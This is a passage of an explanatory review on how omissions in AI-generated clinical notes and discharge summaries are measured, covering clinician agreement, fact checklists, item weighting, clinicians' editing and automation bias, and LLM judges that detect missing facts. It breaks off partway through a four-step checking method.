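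Alpha can also overstate agreement. If two GPs each counted four omissions in every summary, they would agree perfectly on the counts, even if only one of them had noticed that Ruth Ellery's summary left out the ibuprofen change. Moramarco and colleagues therefore also compared the text the GPs marked. The word overlap between two GPs' lists, measured by F1, averaged 0.43 for incorrect statements and 0.27 for omissions.

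Part of that gap comes from wording. GPs reported an incorrect statement by copying it from the note, so two GPs who found the same one recorded the same words. For an omission, each GP typed the missing fact in their own words, which lowered their F1 score, just as rewording a summary lowers its ROUGE score.

### Why the GPs disagreed

Moramarco and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to mistakes in a difficult task and to different styles of note-writing. Some GPs record almost everything a patient says, and others record only the most important facts. A GP who writes brief notes will find fewer omissions in someone else's. Agreement on omissions was 0.54 for one pair of GPs and −0.02 for another, so a developer's results could depend heavily on which two GPs it hired.

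Style matters less for incorrect statements because reviewers can compare them with the recording. The GPs still sometimes disagreed about what counted as incorrect. One doctor's note said that a patient with diabetes didn't check their blood sugar at home. The patient had never said this, and two of the five GPs marked it as an error. But the clinician supervising the study thought the doctor had reasonably inferred it, and found no errors in the note.

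### Thirty-one clinicians and the same summaries

In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters*, Deschepper, Rogge and Colpaert (2026) tested agreement among many more reviewers. They took 30 discharge letters about patients who had died, altered them to prevent identification, and had GPT-4o summarize them. Thirty-one clinicians from hospitals and GP practices around Ghent, Belgium, then evaluated every summary.

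The clinicians answered 33 yes-or-no questions about the content of each summary, such as whether the admission date was correct. When they answered no, they chose a reason. The most common reason was missing information, given in 15.6% of all answers, compared with 3.1% for hallucinations.

On a typical question, 26 of the 31 clinicians gave the same answer. But most answers were yes, so much of this agreement could be due to chance. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement among many reviewers, was 0.198 for missing information and 0.235 for hallucinations.

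The study also reports an ICC of 0.908 for the content questions, but this is probably the reliability of the 31 clinicians' average answer. Kappa for whether the content was correct was 0.240, and if a single reviewer has a reliability of 0.24, the average of 31 reviewers has a reliability of 0.91.

Clinicians agreed least about medication, partly because the instructions were unclear. The prompt told GPT-4o to "show temporary medication", and the clinicians interpreted this instruction in different ways, so they could disagree about a summary that contained no mistake. When a letter listed vitamin D on admission but not at discharge, the model described it as unchanged, which some clinicians called a hallucination. Deschepper and colleagues found that most hallucinations in the medication section concerned whether a drug had started, stopped or changed, rather than the drug itself.

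### Three AI scribes and two sets of instructions

The Composo researchers who audited the PriMock57 reference notes also measured how much a reviewer's instructions affect the number of errors. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes, which produced 565 notes. They wrote 40 of the consultations themselves and took the rest from PriMock57 and ACI-Bench.

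Language models reviewed the notes. Claude Opus 5 searched each note twelve times, flagged 13,678 possible errors, and rated 5,898 of them important enough to check. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then separately tried to refute each of those, and a third model decided when they disagreed. This left 618 errors. Some were duplicates, and the researchers estimate about 265 were distinct.

At least one error remained in 177 notes, or 31.3%. The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medication. One note gave half the paracetamol dose that the doctor had specified. Another replaced the patient's ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed it might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

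The second-largest group was invented names and sexes. The scribes had no access to patient records, which would normally supply these details. Without the invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

Two clinicians checked samples of the errors without knowing which ones the models had upheld. A physician on the research team judged 20 of 21 upheld errors to be genuine, and an independent clinician judged 12 of 12 to be genuine. But they also judged all 13 errors in their samples that the models had rejected to be genuine. The clinicians may have applied a looser standard than the models or tended to accept any error they were shown.

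To test the effect of the standard, Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review 1,295 of the possible errors, from 115 notes, again with the same evidence. The original instruction was to reject a possible error if there was any defensible reason to. The new instruction was to keep it if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor.

| Reviewer and instruction | Possible errors upheld | Notes with an error | Omissions as a share of upheld errors |
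|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% | 33.9% |
| Both, with a third model to settle disagreements, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% | 23.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% | 28.2% |

Changing the instruction raised the share of errors upheld from 9.3% to 79.0%. A scribe company could therefore report, for the same notes, that about a quarter contain an error or that nearly all do. Human reviewers also need to decide how minor an error they will count, and most audits don't measure how that decision affects the results.

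### Why audits disagree about the share of omissions

Omissions made up 23% of the upheld errors in this study. In the other audits that Fox and colleagues compare, the share ranged from 54% to 86%. Differences between the products probably explain some of this variation. In one audit, the same reviewers checked two scribes and found that omissions were 54% of one scribe's errors and 83% of the other's.

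The strict standard also lowers the share of errors that are omissions. The models upheld 24.6% of the possible errors from the search for fabrications, but only 6.1% of those from the search for omissions. A reviewer can check whether an invented drug appears in the transcript, but to judge an omission, they have to decide whether the fact belonged in the note, and there is often a defensible reason to leave it out. If the models had upheld omissions as often as fabrications, omissions would have been the largest category.

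The share of omissions among upheld errors also depended on the reviewer. When both models reviewed the same possible errors under the same strict instruction, omissions made up 22.3% of the errors Claude Opus 5 upheld and 33.9% of those GPT-5.5 upheld. The lenient instruction greatly increased the total number of errors upheld, but its effect on the share of omissions was too small to distinguish from chance.

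Reviewers also differ on where a fact has to appear. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, the models had rejected 10 because the fact was elsewhere in the note. Ben Abacha and colleagues, by contrast, had their annotators mark an omission when a fact was missing from the section where it belonged. If Ruth's summary mentioned the ibuprofen change in the account of her stay but not in the medication list, only one of these audits would count an omission, although a GP who read only the medication list would miss the change.

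These results show that audits could disagree widely even if the products were identical, but they don't show how much of the published range comes from the reviewers. Measuring omissions as a share of all errors is also a poor way to compare products, because a scribe that invents more facts will have a lower share even if it omits just as much. The share of notes with an omission avoids this problem. It was 15.4% in this study and 18% in an audit where doctors checked their own AI-drafted notes.

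### Listing the facts first

Much of the disagreement comes from asking reviewers to decide what a summary should contain while also checking whether it does. A checklist separates these tasks. Clinicians first list the facts that matter for a particular patient, and reviewers then tick off the ones in the summary.

Savkov, Moramarco and colleagues (2022) developed the checklist method in *Consultation Checklists* because the GPs agreed poorly with one another. One clinician listens to the recording and lists every fact mentioned, including irrelevant ones, so that reviewers can check anything a note might contain. The clinician then marks each fact as critical, non-critical or irrelevant. A fact is critical if omitting it could lead to the wrong diagnosis or treatment later.

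Reviewers mark each fact on the list as present or absent and each statement in the note as correct or incorrect, and they don't need to hear the recording to do this. The note's recall is the share of listed facts it includes, and its precision is the share of its statements that are correct. The researchers can also calculate recall for critical facts alone.

Three clinicians used the method on 20 notes that a language model had written from real consultations. Alpha was 0.739 for whether a fact was present and 0.672 for whether a statement was correct, both above Krippendorff's limit. It was 0.969 for the number of facts present or absent in each note, compared with 0.374 for the GPs on omissions.

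That comparison exaggerates the benefit. The two studies used different notes and different numbers of reviewers, and the three clinicians had a practice session where they discussed every disagreement. Longer consultations also have longer lists, so reviewers' counts will vary similarly across consultations even if they disagree about individual facts. The figure of 0.739 is more informative because it measures agreement on each fact.

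The Ghent study also used yes-or-no questions, but the clinicians still disagreed. This is most likely because a question such as whether the medication section is correct leaves each clinician to decide which drugs it should include, whereas a checklist names them.

A checklist for a ten-minute consultation had an average of 56 items and took a clinician about an hour to write. Reviewers then needed about 45 minutes for each pair of notes, including ten minutes to listen to the recording and correct their answers. A developer can reuse the checklists for every new version of its software, which spreads the time spent writing them over more notes.

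Lists can also be incomplete. After listening to the recording, reviewers changed 3.9% of their judgements about whether a statement was correct, usually from incorrect to correct. The researchers give the example of a list that says the patient felt cold but not that they wore extra clothes, so a reviewer marks a true statement about the clothes as incorrect.

Savkov and colleagues also used the checklist as the reference for ROUGE. The correlation between ROUGE-L and the clinicians' judgements was 0.43 when the reference was the doctor's note and 0.64 when it was the checklist. Some of this improvement is circular, because the judgements were based on the same checklist.

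### Checklists in adult and neonatal intensive care

Checklists can also cover a long hospital stay. In *A pilot feasibility study comparing large language models in extracting key information* (Urquhart, Ryan and colleagues, 2024), three clinicians listed the important events in six stays in an Irish intensive care unit. The notes for each stay were 15,000 to 61,000 words long, and the lists had 7 to 22 events. Other doctors gave each summary 1 point for an event it reported properly, 0.5 for a partial mention and 0 for an omission.

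GPT-4 scored an average of 41.5%, ChatGPT 19.2% and Llama 2 16.5%. The researchers conclude that no model identified more than 40% of the important events, although their own figure for GPT-4 is slightly higher. These were 2023 models, and the researchers had to feed them the notes in pieces, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. They still show how much a fluent summary can leave out. GPT-4's summaries scored 3.3 out of 5 for readability, and reviewers praised their organization but complained that they omitted crucial details.

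Every event on a list counted equally. Each event was worth 14% of the score for the stay with 7 events, but less than 5% for the stay with 22, so omitting one lowered the score more when the list was short, whether or not the omission was more dangerous. One reviewer complained that Llama 2 left out significant treatments but included minor ones, a problem that an unweighted score would not show.

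*Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* (Singh, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) used one fixed checklist for all patients in a neonatal intensive care unit in India. Clinicians chose its 72 items, such as how the baby was fed, the duration of each drug and the results of eye screening. A missing item counted as an omission only if the baby's record contained the information. GPT-4o mini wrote summaries for 401 admissions and scored both its own summaries and the doctors' against the checklist.

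| Omissions | AI summaries | Doctors' summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Vital signs | 119 | 1,032 |
| Procedures | 20 | 342 |
| Medications | 409 | 489 |
| All sections | 1,010 | 2,703 |

The AI summaries had 63% fewer omissions overall but only 16% fewer for medications. Vital signs, such as heart rate and blood pressure, accounted for 38% of the doctors' omissions. Doctors may have left out many of these readings on purpose, because a baby's next doctor rarely needs the full range of heart rates from the stay. On the list, a missing heart rate range counted as much as a missing drug dose.

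The comparison also favored the software because the researchers revised its prompts 15 times, using the omissions the list had revealed, while the doctors wrote their summaries during ordinary work. Singh and colleagues show that a fixed list can help developers find and fix gaps, but their study is much weaker evidence that the AI summaries were safer.

### Who should write the list

A fixed list takes little effort to apply and makes patients easier to compare. It works best when patients have similar needs, as many newborn babies do. For most hospital stays, the most important fact may not be on any standard list. A reviewer could not tell from the item "Medications" that Ruth's summary must say the team stopped her ibuprofen because of the ulcer.

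A list for each patient can include that fact, but its contents depend on who writes it. Savkov and colleagues had two clinicians write separate lists for the same ten mock consultations. About 94% of the items on the first clinician's list also appeared on the second's, but only 78% of the second's items appeared on the first's, because the second clinician included more detail. The figures were almost the same for critical items, and roughly one in five of the items that the second clinician considered critical did not appear on the first clinician's list at all.

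In a consultation about a swollen elbow, one clinician considered it critical that the patient first noticed the problem in the shower, while the other marked this as irrelevant. They also disagreed about whether a peanut allergy was non-critical or irrelevant. If only one person wrote the checklist, it would make reviewers agree with each other but hide this disagreement about what mattered.

Two clinicians could write their lists independently and settle the differences before anyone scores a summary. At least one of them should be the kind of doctor who will use the summary. A hospital specialist might list the endoscopy findings in detail, while Ruth's GP needs to know which prescriptions to cancel. Some research groups now have language models draft the lists, which is faster but still leaves open which facts belong on them.

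The people who write a checklist should also finish it before they see the summaries. Savkov and colleagues had clinicians read two computer-written notes before finalizing a list, to check that the items had the right level of detail. This could make the clinicians more likely to add facts that the software tends to include.

The wording of each item matters too. If an item is just "ibuprofen", a reviewer could tick it for a summary that tells the GP to continue the drug. "Ibuprofen stopped permanently because of the ulcer" prevents this, but it combines two facts. Splitting it into the decision and the reason would show which one was missing.

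### How to weight the items

An unweighted checklist score can be high even when the most important facts are missing. Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026), in *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models on Expert-Authored Clinical Reasoning*, tested GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on five difficult clinical scenarios. Clinicians had written 184 criteria for the answers and weighted them from 1 to 5. The models met 80% to 90% of the lowest-weighted criteria but only 32% to 42% of the critical ones.

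These tests measured clinical reasoning rather than summarization, and the critical criteria may have been harder to meet. But an unweighted score would have given the models as much credit for an easy, minor point as for a critical one.

Weights reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. Suppose Ruth's checklist has five critical facts, worth 5 points each, and five minor ones, worth 1 point each. The critical facts are the bleeding ulcer, the stopped ibuprofen, the restarted apixaban, the reason for the omeprazole and the second endoscopy.

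| Summary | Unweighted score | Weighted score | Critical facts missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the ibuprofen change missing | 9/10 = 90% | 25/30 = 83% | 1 |
| All five minor facts missing | 5/10 = 50% | 25/30 = 83% | 0 |

Without weights, the dangerous summary scores much higher than the second one, which would be safe for Ruth's GP to use. Weighting the facts only produces a tie. Raising the critical weight to 10 would break the tie, but a longer list of minor facts could restore it, because the score is a sum and enough trivial details can offset a missing drug change.

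Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, therefore propose capping the total score when a safety-critical item is missing, however good the rest of the answer is, but they have not yet tested the idea. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Model* (2026) recommends a separate warning flag instead. Before seeing an answer, clinicians decide which errors and omissions would trigger the flag. They then report the flag alongside the score, so that a high total cannot hide it.

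The simplest approach for discharge summaries is to fail any that lack a critical fact. A developer would then report the share that failed, as it could report the share with low thoroughness scores on the PDSQI-9.

The main objection to this rule is that clinicians also disagree about which facts are critical. In the checklist study, agreement between reviewers on the importance of statements in the notes was only 0.522 (alpha). Clinicians may also label too many facts critical. For the patient with the swollen elbow, one clinician marked 23 of the 29 items as critical, including that the patient ran two or three times a week, so a note that omitted this would fail under a strict rule.

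Long lists of critical facts also make the rule less useful for comparing systems. If a model includes each critical fact 98% of the time, and the omissions are independent, about 10% of its summaries will fail with five critical facts and about 33% with 20. Clinicians should therefore call a fact critical only if its absence would probably change what the next doctor does, and score the other facts separately.

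A summary that passes the checklist could still be unsafe. If Ruth had told a nurse about a penicillin allergy, and the clinicians who wrote the checklist had missed the nurse's note about it, a summary that omitted the allergy would pass.

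## Whether clinicians notice missing facts when they use a summary

Hospitals rely on the clinician who signs an AI draft, or the one who later reads it, to catch errors that testing missed. The studies of error marking and checklists provide little evidence of how well this works. Most of the reviewers had the patient's record or the recording in front of them, knew their job was to find errors, and could take their time, while a doctor who signs a discharge summary has other patients waiting.

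The hospital doctor who signs Ruth Ellery's summary could notice that it leaves out the ibuprofen change, since they may remember the decision or could find it in her notes. Her GP has only the summary and an old repeat prescription, and nothing in the summary would look wrong.

Researchers have studied the problem in three main ways, which treat an unnoticed omission very differently.

| Method | What the researchers do | An omission that nobody notices |
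|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Put known errors into drafts and count how many the doctors catch | Counts as missed |
| Edits and feedback | Record what doctors change in real drafts or complain about | Leaves no trace |
| Questions about a patient | Compare doctors' answers with and without a summary | Shows up only if a question depends on the missing fact |

### Planted errors

In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the objective errors. If doctors caught omissions in discharge summaries at the same rate, and six drafts in 100 left out a critical fact, at least four of those six would still reach the next clinician without it.

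Other researchers expect omissions to be harder to catch than false statements. *For the record*, a 2026 review of AI scribes, explains that the reader has to notice what is missing instead of correcting what is there. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, also write that missing information is harder to detect than hallucinations, but they did not measure how many of each their doctors overlooked. Biro and colleagues measured this and found little difference between the two.

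However, their result may not apply to summaries. A doctor can tell from a patient's message roughly what the reply should cover, but a discharge summary has to cover a whole hospital stay. Detection rates also depend on which errors the researchers plant, since doctors may overlook errors about allergies more or less often than errors about dose changes. Doctors who know they are in an experiment may also read more carefully than they would on a busy ward.

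### Errors that survive editing

Researchers can also follow a model's own errors from the draft to the signed record. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 153 children leaving a pediatric emergency department to have their discharge documents either drafted by a language model for a clinician to check or put together by staff from templates. The analysis covered 58 AI-assisted cases and 59 conventional ones.

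Clinicians removed 18 of the model's 22 unsupported additions but corrected only 6 of its 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations. A wrong expansion might turn "MS", which a cardiologist had used for mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve), into "multiple sclerosis". This is easy to skim past because the wrong phrase appears where the reader expects a diagnosis.

The clinicians had edited 48 of the 58 drafts, but 20 of these 44 errors still reached the final record. A hospital that tracked only edits might therefore overestimate how carefully clinicians were checking. None of the 117 final records contained a discrepancy rated as seriously consequential, although with only 58 AI-assisted cases, the true rate could still be as high as 5%. Yesil gives no figures for omissions, so the trial is evidence only about fabrications and distortions.

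Editing can also remove facts. In a South Korean study described by JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine, six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 cases, with and without an AI draft. On a five-point scale for completeness, the unedited drafts averaged 4.34, the edited drafts 4.23, and the notes written without AI 4.03. The physicians may have cut unneeded details, but a hospital can't assume that a doctor's edits will fill the gaps in a draft.

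### Three minutes to edit

In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) had doctors work under a time limit. The study used 100 hospital stays of four to eight days at NYU Langone Health in New York. Each stay had two brief hospital courses, one written by the patient's own clinicians and one by Epic's software, which used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

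Ten residents edited the texts without knowing who or what had written them. They had ten minutes to read a patient's record and then three minutes to improve each text. Eight senior hospital doctors, who also had ten minutes with each record, then compared the edited versions.

| Average per text | AI drafts | Clinicians' texts |
|---|---|---|
| Words before editing | 282 | 226 |
| Words after editing | 237 | 207 |
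| Share of text edited | 31.5% | 44.8% |
| Characters added | 197 | 359 |
| Characters removed | 396 | 422 |

The residents changed less of the AI drafts, either because the drafts needed less work or because their faults were harder to see. For omissions, the senior doctors' ratings support the first explanation. The doctors rated the edited AI versions as more complete, by an average of 3 points on a scale from −10 (clinicians' version much better) to 10 (AI version much better).

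These ratings compare one version with the other, though. If both versions left out a drug change, senior doctors would rate them equal whether or not they noticed the omission. The study therefore can't show how many omissions remained after editing.

In 52 of the 200 comparisons, the senior doctors judged that the clinicians' version had fewer false statements, though usually only slightly fewer. They favored the AI version in 19 and saw no difference in 129. Small and colleagues did not assess whether any of these errors could have harmed a patient.

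Small and colleagues describe the result as the first evidence that AI drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors. But the senior doctors rated only the edited texts, so the AI drafts may have contained more errors to begin with. The models could not read a whole stay at once and had to work from summaries of summaries, which often put events in the wrong order. Newer models don't need this workaround. Small and colleagues also acknowledge that three minutes may have been too short, which would have let more errors through than in normal practice.

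### Trust in a polished draft

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that it is a particular risk when clinicians are short of time or have a heavy workload. Hospitals often buy AI tools to reduce that workload, but the tools may reduce it only if clinicians check the output less carefully.

The NYU residents did not know which texts the software had written, so unless they recognized its style, they had no reason to trust a text for being machine-written. If the AI drafts did make them less careful, fluent writing is a more likely cause. A summary can read smoothly with a critical fact missing, as Ruth's would without the sentence about ibuprofen.

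NYU and Epic have since added citations that let a doctor click on a fact and see the note it came from. This makes a wrong dose easier to check, but a missing fact has no citation. NYU also planned a randomized trial in which only some clinicians would have the tool, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*. Such a trial could show whether the tool makes the final notes better or worse, if somebody checks them against the records.

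In a survey at a seven-hospital health system, 45.9% of clinicians were comfortable relying on Epic's summaries with little verification, according to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026). On average, the summaries drew on 5.8% of a patient's available notes. Many of the other notes were probably repetitive or irrelevant, but a clinician who reads only the summary can't tell whether one of them recorded an important drug change.

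Clinicians have accepted harmful output from a different kind of tool in ordinary work. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports on software that gave treatment advice at 16 clinics in Kenya. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 patient encounters, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final record. In 118 encounters, the software also helped clinicians remove all the risk that reviewers had found in their original notes. Clinicians may treat a summary differently from advice, so these figures don't show how often they would accept a faulty summary.

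### What doctors report

Kahl and colleagues asked doctors at UC San Diego what was wrong with Epic's chart summaries before the hospital introduced them. Six emergency physicians and four primary care doctors tried the summary tool on recent patients' records in a test version of the software. They gave feedback on 208 summaries and wrote comments on 147 of them. Two reviewers then sorted the comments by type.

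Forty-six comments were about missing information, and 5 were about hallucinations or other false statements. One summary left out that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although this was in one of the notes the tool had summarized. Another described the narrowing of a heart valve as moderate, although a note had described it as severe.

The tool used the original GPT-4 from March 2023 and could process only about 8,000 tokens at a time, including its own output. Another 27 comments mentioned such technical limits, and one doctor complained that the tool had summarized only two notes. A current model could process far more of the record, so the number of omissions is probably out of date.

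The supplier's feedback form required doctors to mark each summary as positive or negative, but they criticized some of the summaries they had marked positive in their comments. The hospital would have missed those problems if it had collected only the ratings. It still has no information about omissions the doctors didn't notice, either in the 147 summaries with comments or in the other 61.

The Stanford trial collected feedback during real care. The doctors used AI text in the final summary for 219 of 384 discharges (57%). They also gave feedback on 100 drafts, reporting omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in 2. They judged that 88 of the drafts had no potential for harm, even unedited. They rated one as likely to cause moderate harm, but two investigators reviewed it and decided that the instruction in question posed no risk, according to TechTarget.

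These doctors were well placed to spot omissions because they were treating the patients. But the 25% includes only drafts in which a doctor noticed something missing. If no draft had more than one omission and the doctors noticed one in three, 75% of drafts would have had an omission.

The harm ratings have the same weakness, because a doctor who hasn't noticed that a summary omits a drug change can't rate the harm the omission might cause. The Stanford researchers wrote that the omissions "were identifiable during physician review". That had to be true of the omissions in their data, because an omission was recorded only if a physician identified it.

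The doctors also commented mostly on drafts they had chosen to use, giving feedback on 88 of the 219 they used and 12 of the 165 they didn't. If they rejected some drafts because important facts were missing, the feedback would understate the problem.

The omissions clinicians did report were often plans for stable long-term conditions, or doubts about the diagnosis. The researchers said these omissions did not affect immediate decisions about care. A GP who takes over weeks later may need that information, particularly if the summary presents an uncertain diagnosis as settled.

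The doctors' impressions of the time they saved were also unreliable. More than 65% thought the tool saved them time, and nearly a third estimated that it saved more than 15 minutes per summary. In the hospital's electronic health record logs, the median time fell from 10.7 minutes before the trial to 7.8 minutes during it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Feedback is more useful for ranking errors by frequency than for estimating how often each occurs. In both studies, doctors reported omissions at least nine times as often as fabrications. If they overlook omissions at least as often as fabrications, the real gap is at least as wide as the reported one.

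### Answering questions with and without a summary

If a summary leaves out a fact and a doctor answers a test question wrongly as a result, researchers can see the wrong answer even if no one noticed the omission.

Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, tested eight physicians on the records of eight patients with heart failure. Each physician answered 19 questions about every patient, such as whether the patient had had a heart ultrasound in the past six months. For half the patients, they had only the record, and for the other half they also had a summary written by GPT-4o. This crossover design reduces the effect of differences between physicians. Two members of the research team prepared the correct answers by reviewing the records with no time limit.

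The physicians answered 86.7% of questions correctly with a summary and 88.1% without one. They averaged 9.5 minutes per patient with a summary and 10.3 minutes without one. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

This is reassuring, but it is far from proof that the summaries were safe to rely on. There were so few physicians and patients that the results are compatible with summaries lowering accuracy by about five percentage points, or one extra wrong answer per patient. The score also weighted every question equally, however dangerous a wrong answer might be.

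The design also made omissions less likely to cause wrong answers. The researchers gave GPT-4o a list of the facts that matter in heart failure, and the questions covered many of them. The physicians knew from the questions what to look for, and they could open the full record whenever they doubted the summary. Verma and colleagues point out that in ordinary work, clinicians have to think of the relevant questions themselves.

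The physicians also recorded where they found each answer. They relied on the summary alone for 69.5% of the questions, but this share varied with the kind of fact.

| Question about | Answered from the summary alone |
|---|---|
| Heart procedures | 82.7% |
| Heart valve disease | 82.7% |
| Dose of diuretic (a drug that removes excess fluid) | 51.7% |
| Reasons not to give an ACE inhibitor (a common heart drug) | 27.6% |

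A physician can learn about a heart procedure from a summary that lists it, but when a summary mentions no reason to avoid ACE inhibitors, the physician can't tell whether there is none or the summary left one out. Verma and colleagues suggest this is why the physicians went back to the record so often for the question about ACE inhibitors.

That caution is sensible, but clinicians need both the record and a reason to check it. A physician in the experiment had a reason because a question about ACE inhibitors was on the screen. When Ruth's GP renews her ibuprofen, nobody asks whether the hospital stopped it, and the practice may not have the hospital notes that would show this.

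## Language models as detectors of omissions

The doctor who signs a summary and the GP who reads it may have no reason to look for a missing fact. A hospital could use a second language model, an LLM judge, to compare every summary with its source record, including the many that no clinician has time to check.

### Why developers use LLM judges

Developers turned to LLM judges because clinicians' reviews were too slow and overlap scores too crude.

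*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used language models as judges. Depending on the study, the judge scores a text against written criteria, picks the better of two texts, checks facts against a reference or assigns a safety label. Judges often showed moderate to strong agreement with experts, but agreement varied widely between tasks. Judges can also be biased towards longer answers, the first answer in a pair, or text from a related model.

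### A model that fills in the PDSQI-9

Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, tested whether a language model could fill in the PDSQI-9 as physicians do. They reused the 200 summaries and the ratings from the scale's original test, setting aside 40 summaries to test the models. Each model received the patient's notes, the summary and the scoring rules, as the seven physicians had.

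The best judge was o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025, with five worked examples in its prompt. The researchers ran it seven times on each summary and compared its median scores with the physicians' medians. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) was 0.818, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.677. One evaluation took 22 seconds and cost about 5 cents, while a physician took about ten minutes.

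According to the 2026 review *Artificial Authority*, worked examples made GPT-4o and some other models worse at scoring summaries. Having several models discuss the scores lowered the best ICC to 0.768. In one case, two models agreed on a 5 for a summary's organization, while o3-mini on its own gave it a 3, the same as the physicians' median.

An ICC of 0.818 is good evidence that a model can reproduce physicians' overall ratings, at least when many of the summaries are deliberately flawed. It is much weaker evidence that the model can detect omissions. Only one attribute, thoroughness, is meant to capture them, so a model could agree well with physicians across the whole scale and still be poor at finding missing facts. A model and a physician can also give the same score for different reasons. A physician might give Ruth Ellery's summary a 3 for thoroughness because it leaves out the ibuprofen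 change, while a model gives it a 3 because it leaves out her follow-up endoscopy.

### Five hundred pairs of notes

To measure directly whether judges find omissions, researchers need notes with known omissions. In August 2026, Fox and colleagues published a benchmark of this kind. Each pair in the benchmark consists of a note that models had repaired using a list of facts from the transcript, and a copy of that note with one error introduced.

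The benchmark has 500 pairs. In 298 of them the copy has an omission, and in 202 it has an added or altered statement. The main test used 495 pairs.

Removing a fact completely was often difficult because about a third of the facts in the notes appeared in more than one place. A panel of models rejected 44% of the attempts, mostly because the fact was still there in some form or the note no longer read naturally. The benchmark therefore also includes omissions that leave behind a fragment of the original statement or a full repetition of the fact elsewhere in the note.

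The researchers tested eight simple judge designs, all using the same GPT model. They varied whether the judge checked only that the transcript supported the note or also looked for missing information, whether it answered yes or no or gave a score from 0 to 10, and whether they ran it once or eight times. Discrimination is the share of pairs in which the judge scored the flawed copy worse than the intact note, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5.

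| What the judge checks | Answer | Runs | Discrimination, added or altered content | Discrimination, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Intact notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support only | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support only | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support only | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
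| Support and missing information | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and missing information | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and missing information | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and missing information | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

All eight designs recognized added or altered content well, with discrimination of 0.79 to 0.94, but discrimination for omissions was only 0.50 to 0.63. Low scores are unsurprising for judges that were not instructed to look for omissions, but even the best design with that instruction scored only 0.634.

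The flag rates matter more in practice because a hospital has only one version of each note and no intact copy to compare it with. The best design flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of intact ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The yes/no judges that looked for missing information flagged about 40% of notes with an omission, but also nearly a third of intact notes.

Two of the designs showed the same pattern with a Gemini model, which scored above 0.95 on added or altered content but 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. One of these designs did better on single notes, flagging about 20% of notes with an omission and at most 3.6% of intact notes. How many omissions a judge detects therefore depends partly on the model, and newer models may do better. Physicians don't seem to have the same weakness, since those who reviewed messages with planted errors caught omissions about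 as often as false statements.

### Why judges miss omissions

Fox and colleagues argue that an omission gives the judge nothing to check. The judge can search the transcript for a drug mentioned in the note and find that nobody prescribed it, but if the note leaves out a drug, nothing in the note prompts that search.

In AbsenceBench, an earlier study outside medicine, models found inserted text far more easily than deleted text, even when they were given both versions. The paper attributes this to attention, the mechanism that lets a model relate one piece of text to another, because a gap contains no text to relate to. Models did better when a placeholder marked each gap, but nobody checking a real note knows where the gaps are.

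If this explanation is right, asking the same open question in a different way should not help much. Rewording the prompt, changing the answer format and running the judge more often mostly changed how readily the judge flagged any note. The researchers also tried a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the best-scoring versions, but its gains disappeared on new notes.

One change of wording did improve detection, in a judge that the researchers' company, Composo, uses commercially. The judge's prompt originally included a line stating that omissions were not errors. Replacing that line with an instruction to report omissions raised the share of omissions caught from 16.4% to 25.6%, but the judge still flagged 12.1% of intact notes. Deleting the line without replacing it lowered the share caught to 13.1%.

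Letting the model reason for longer before answering also helped, raising one judge's discrimination on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67. But the same judges also got better at detecting added or altered content, so the gap between detecting omissions and detecting these other errors remained.

### Listing the facts, then checking each one

Turning the open question into many specific ones worked better. In Ruth's case, the judge would check whether the summary says that the team stopped her ibuprofen, instead of having to decide whether anything was missing.

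The researchers built a system that does this in four steps:

1. A model lists the clinically relevant facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
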